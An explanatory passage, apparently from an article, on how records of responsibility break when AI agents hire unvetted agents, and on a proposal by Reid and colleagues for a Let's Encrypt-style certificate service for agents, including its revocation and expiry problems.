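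The chain of records also breaks if an agent hires another agent outside the agreement. Suppose the haulier's agent finds a driver's agent on the open internet that has signed nothing. The hotel cannot reliably find out who owns it. Reid and colleagues say that agents need something like Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates to websites so that browsers can check which site they have reached. Withdrawing a credential would still be difficult, because nobody can notify everyone who might rely on it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works for one delivery but not for an agent that runs for years. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise such a service, but none has done so.
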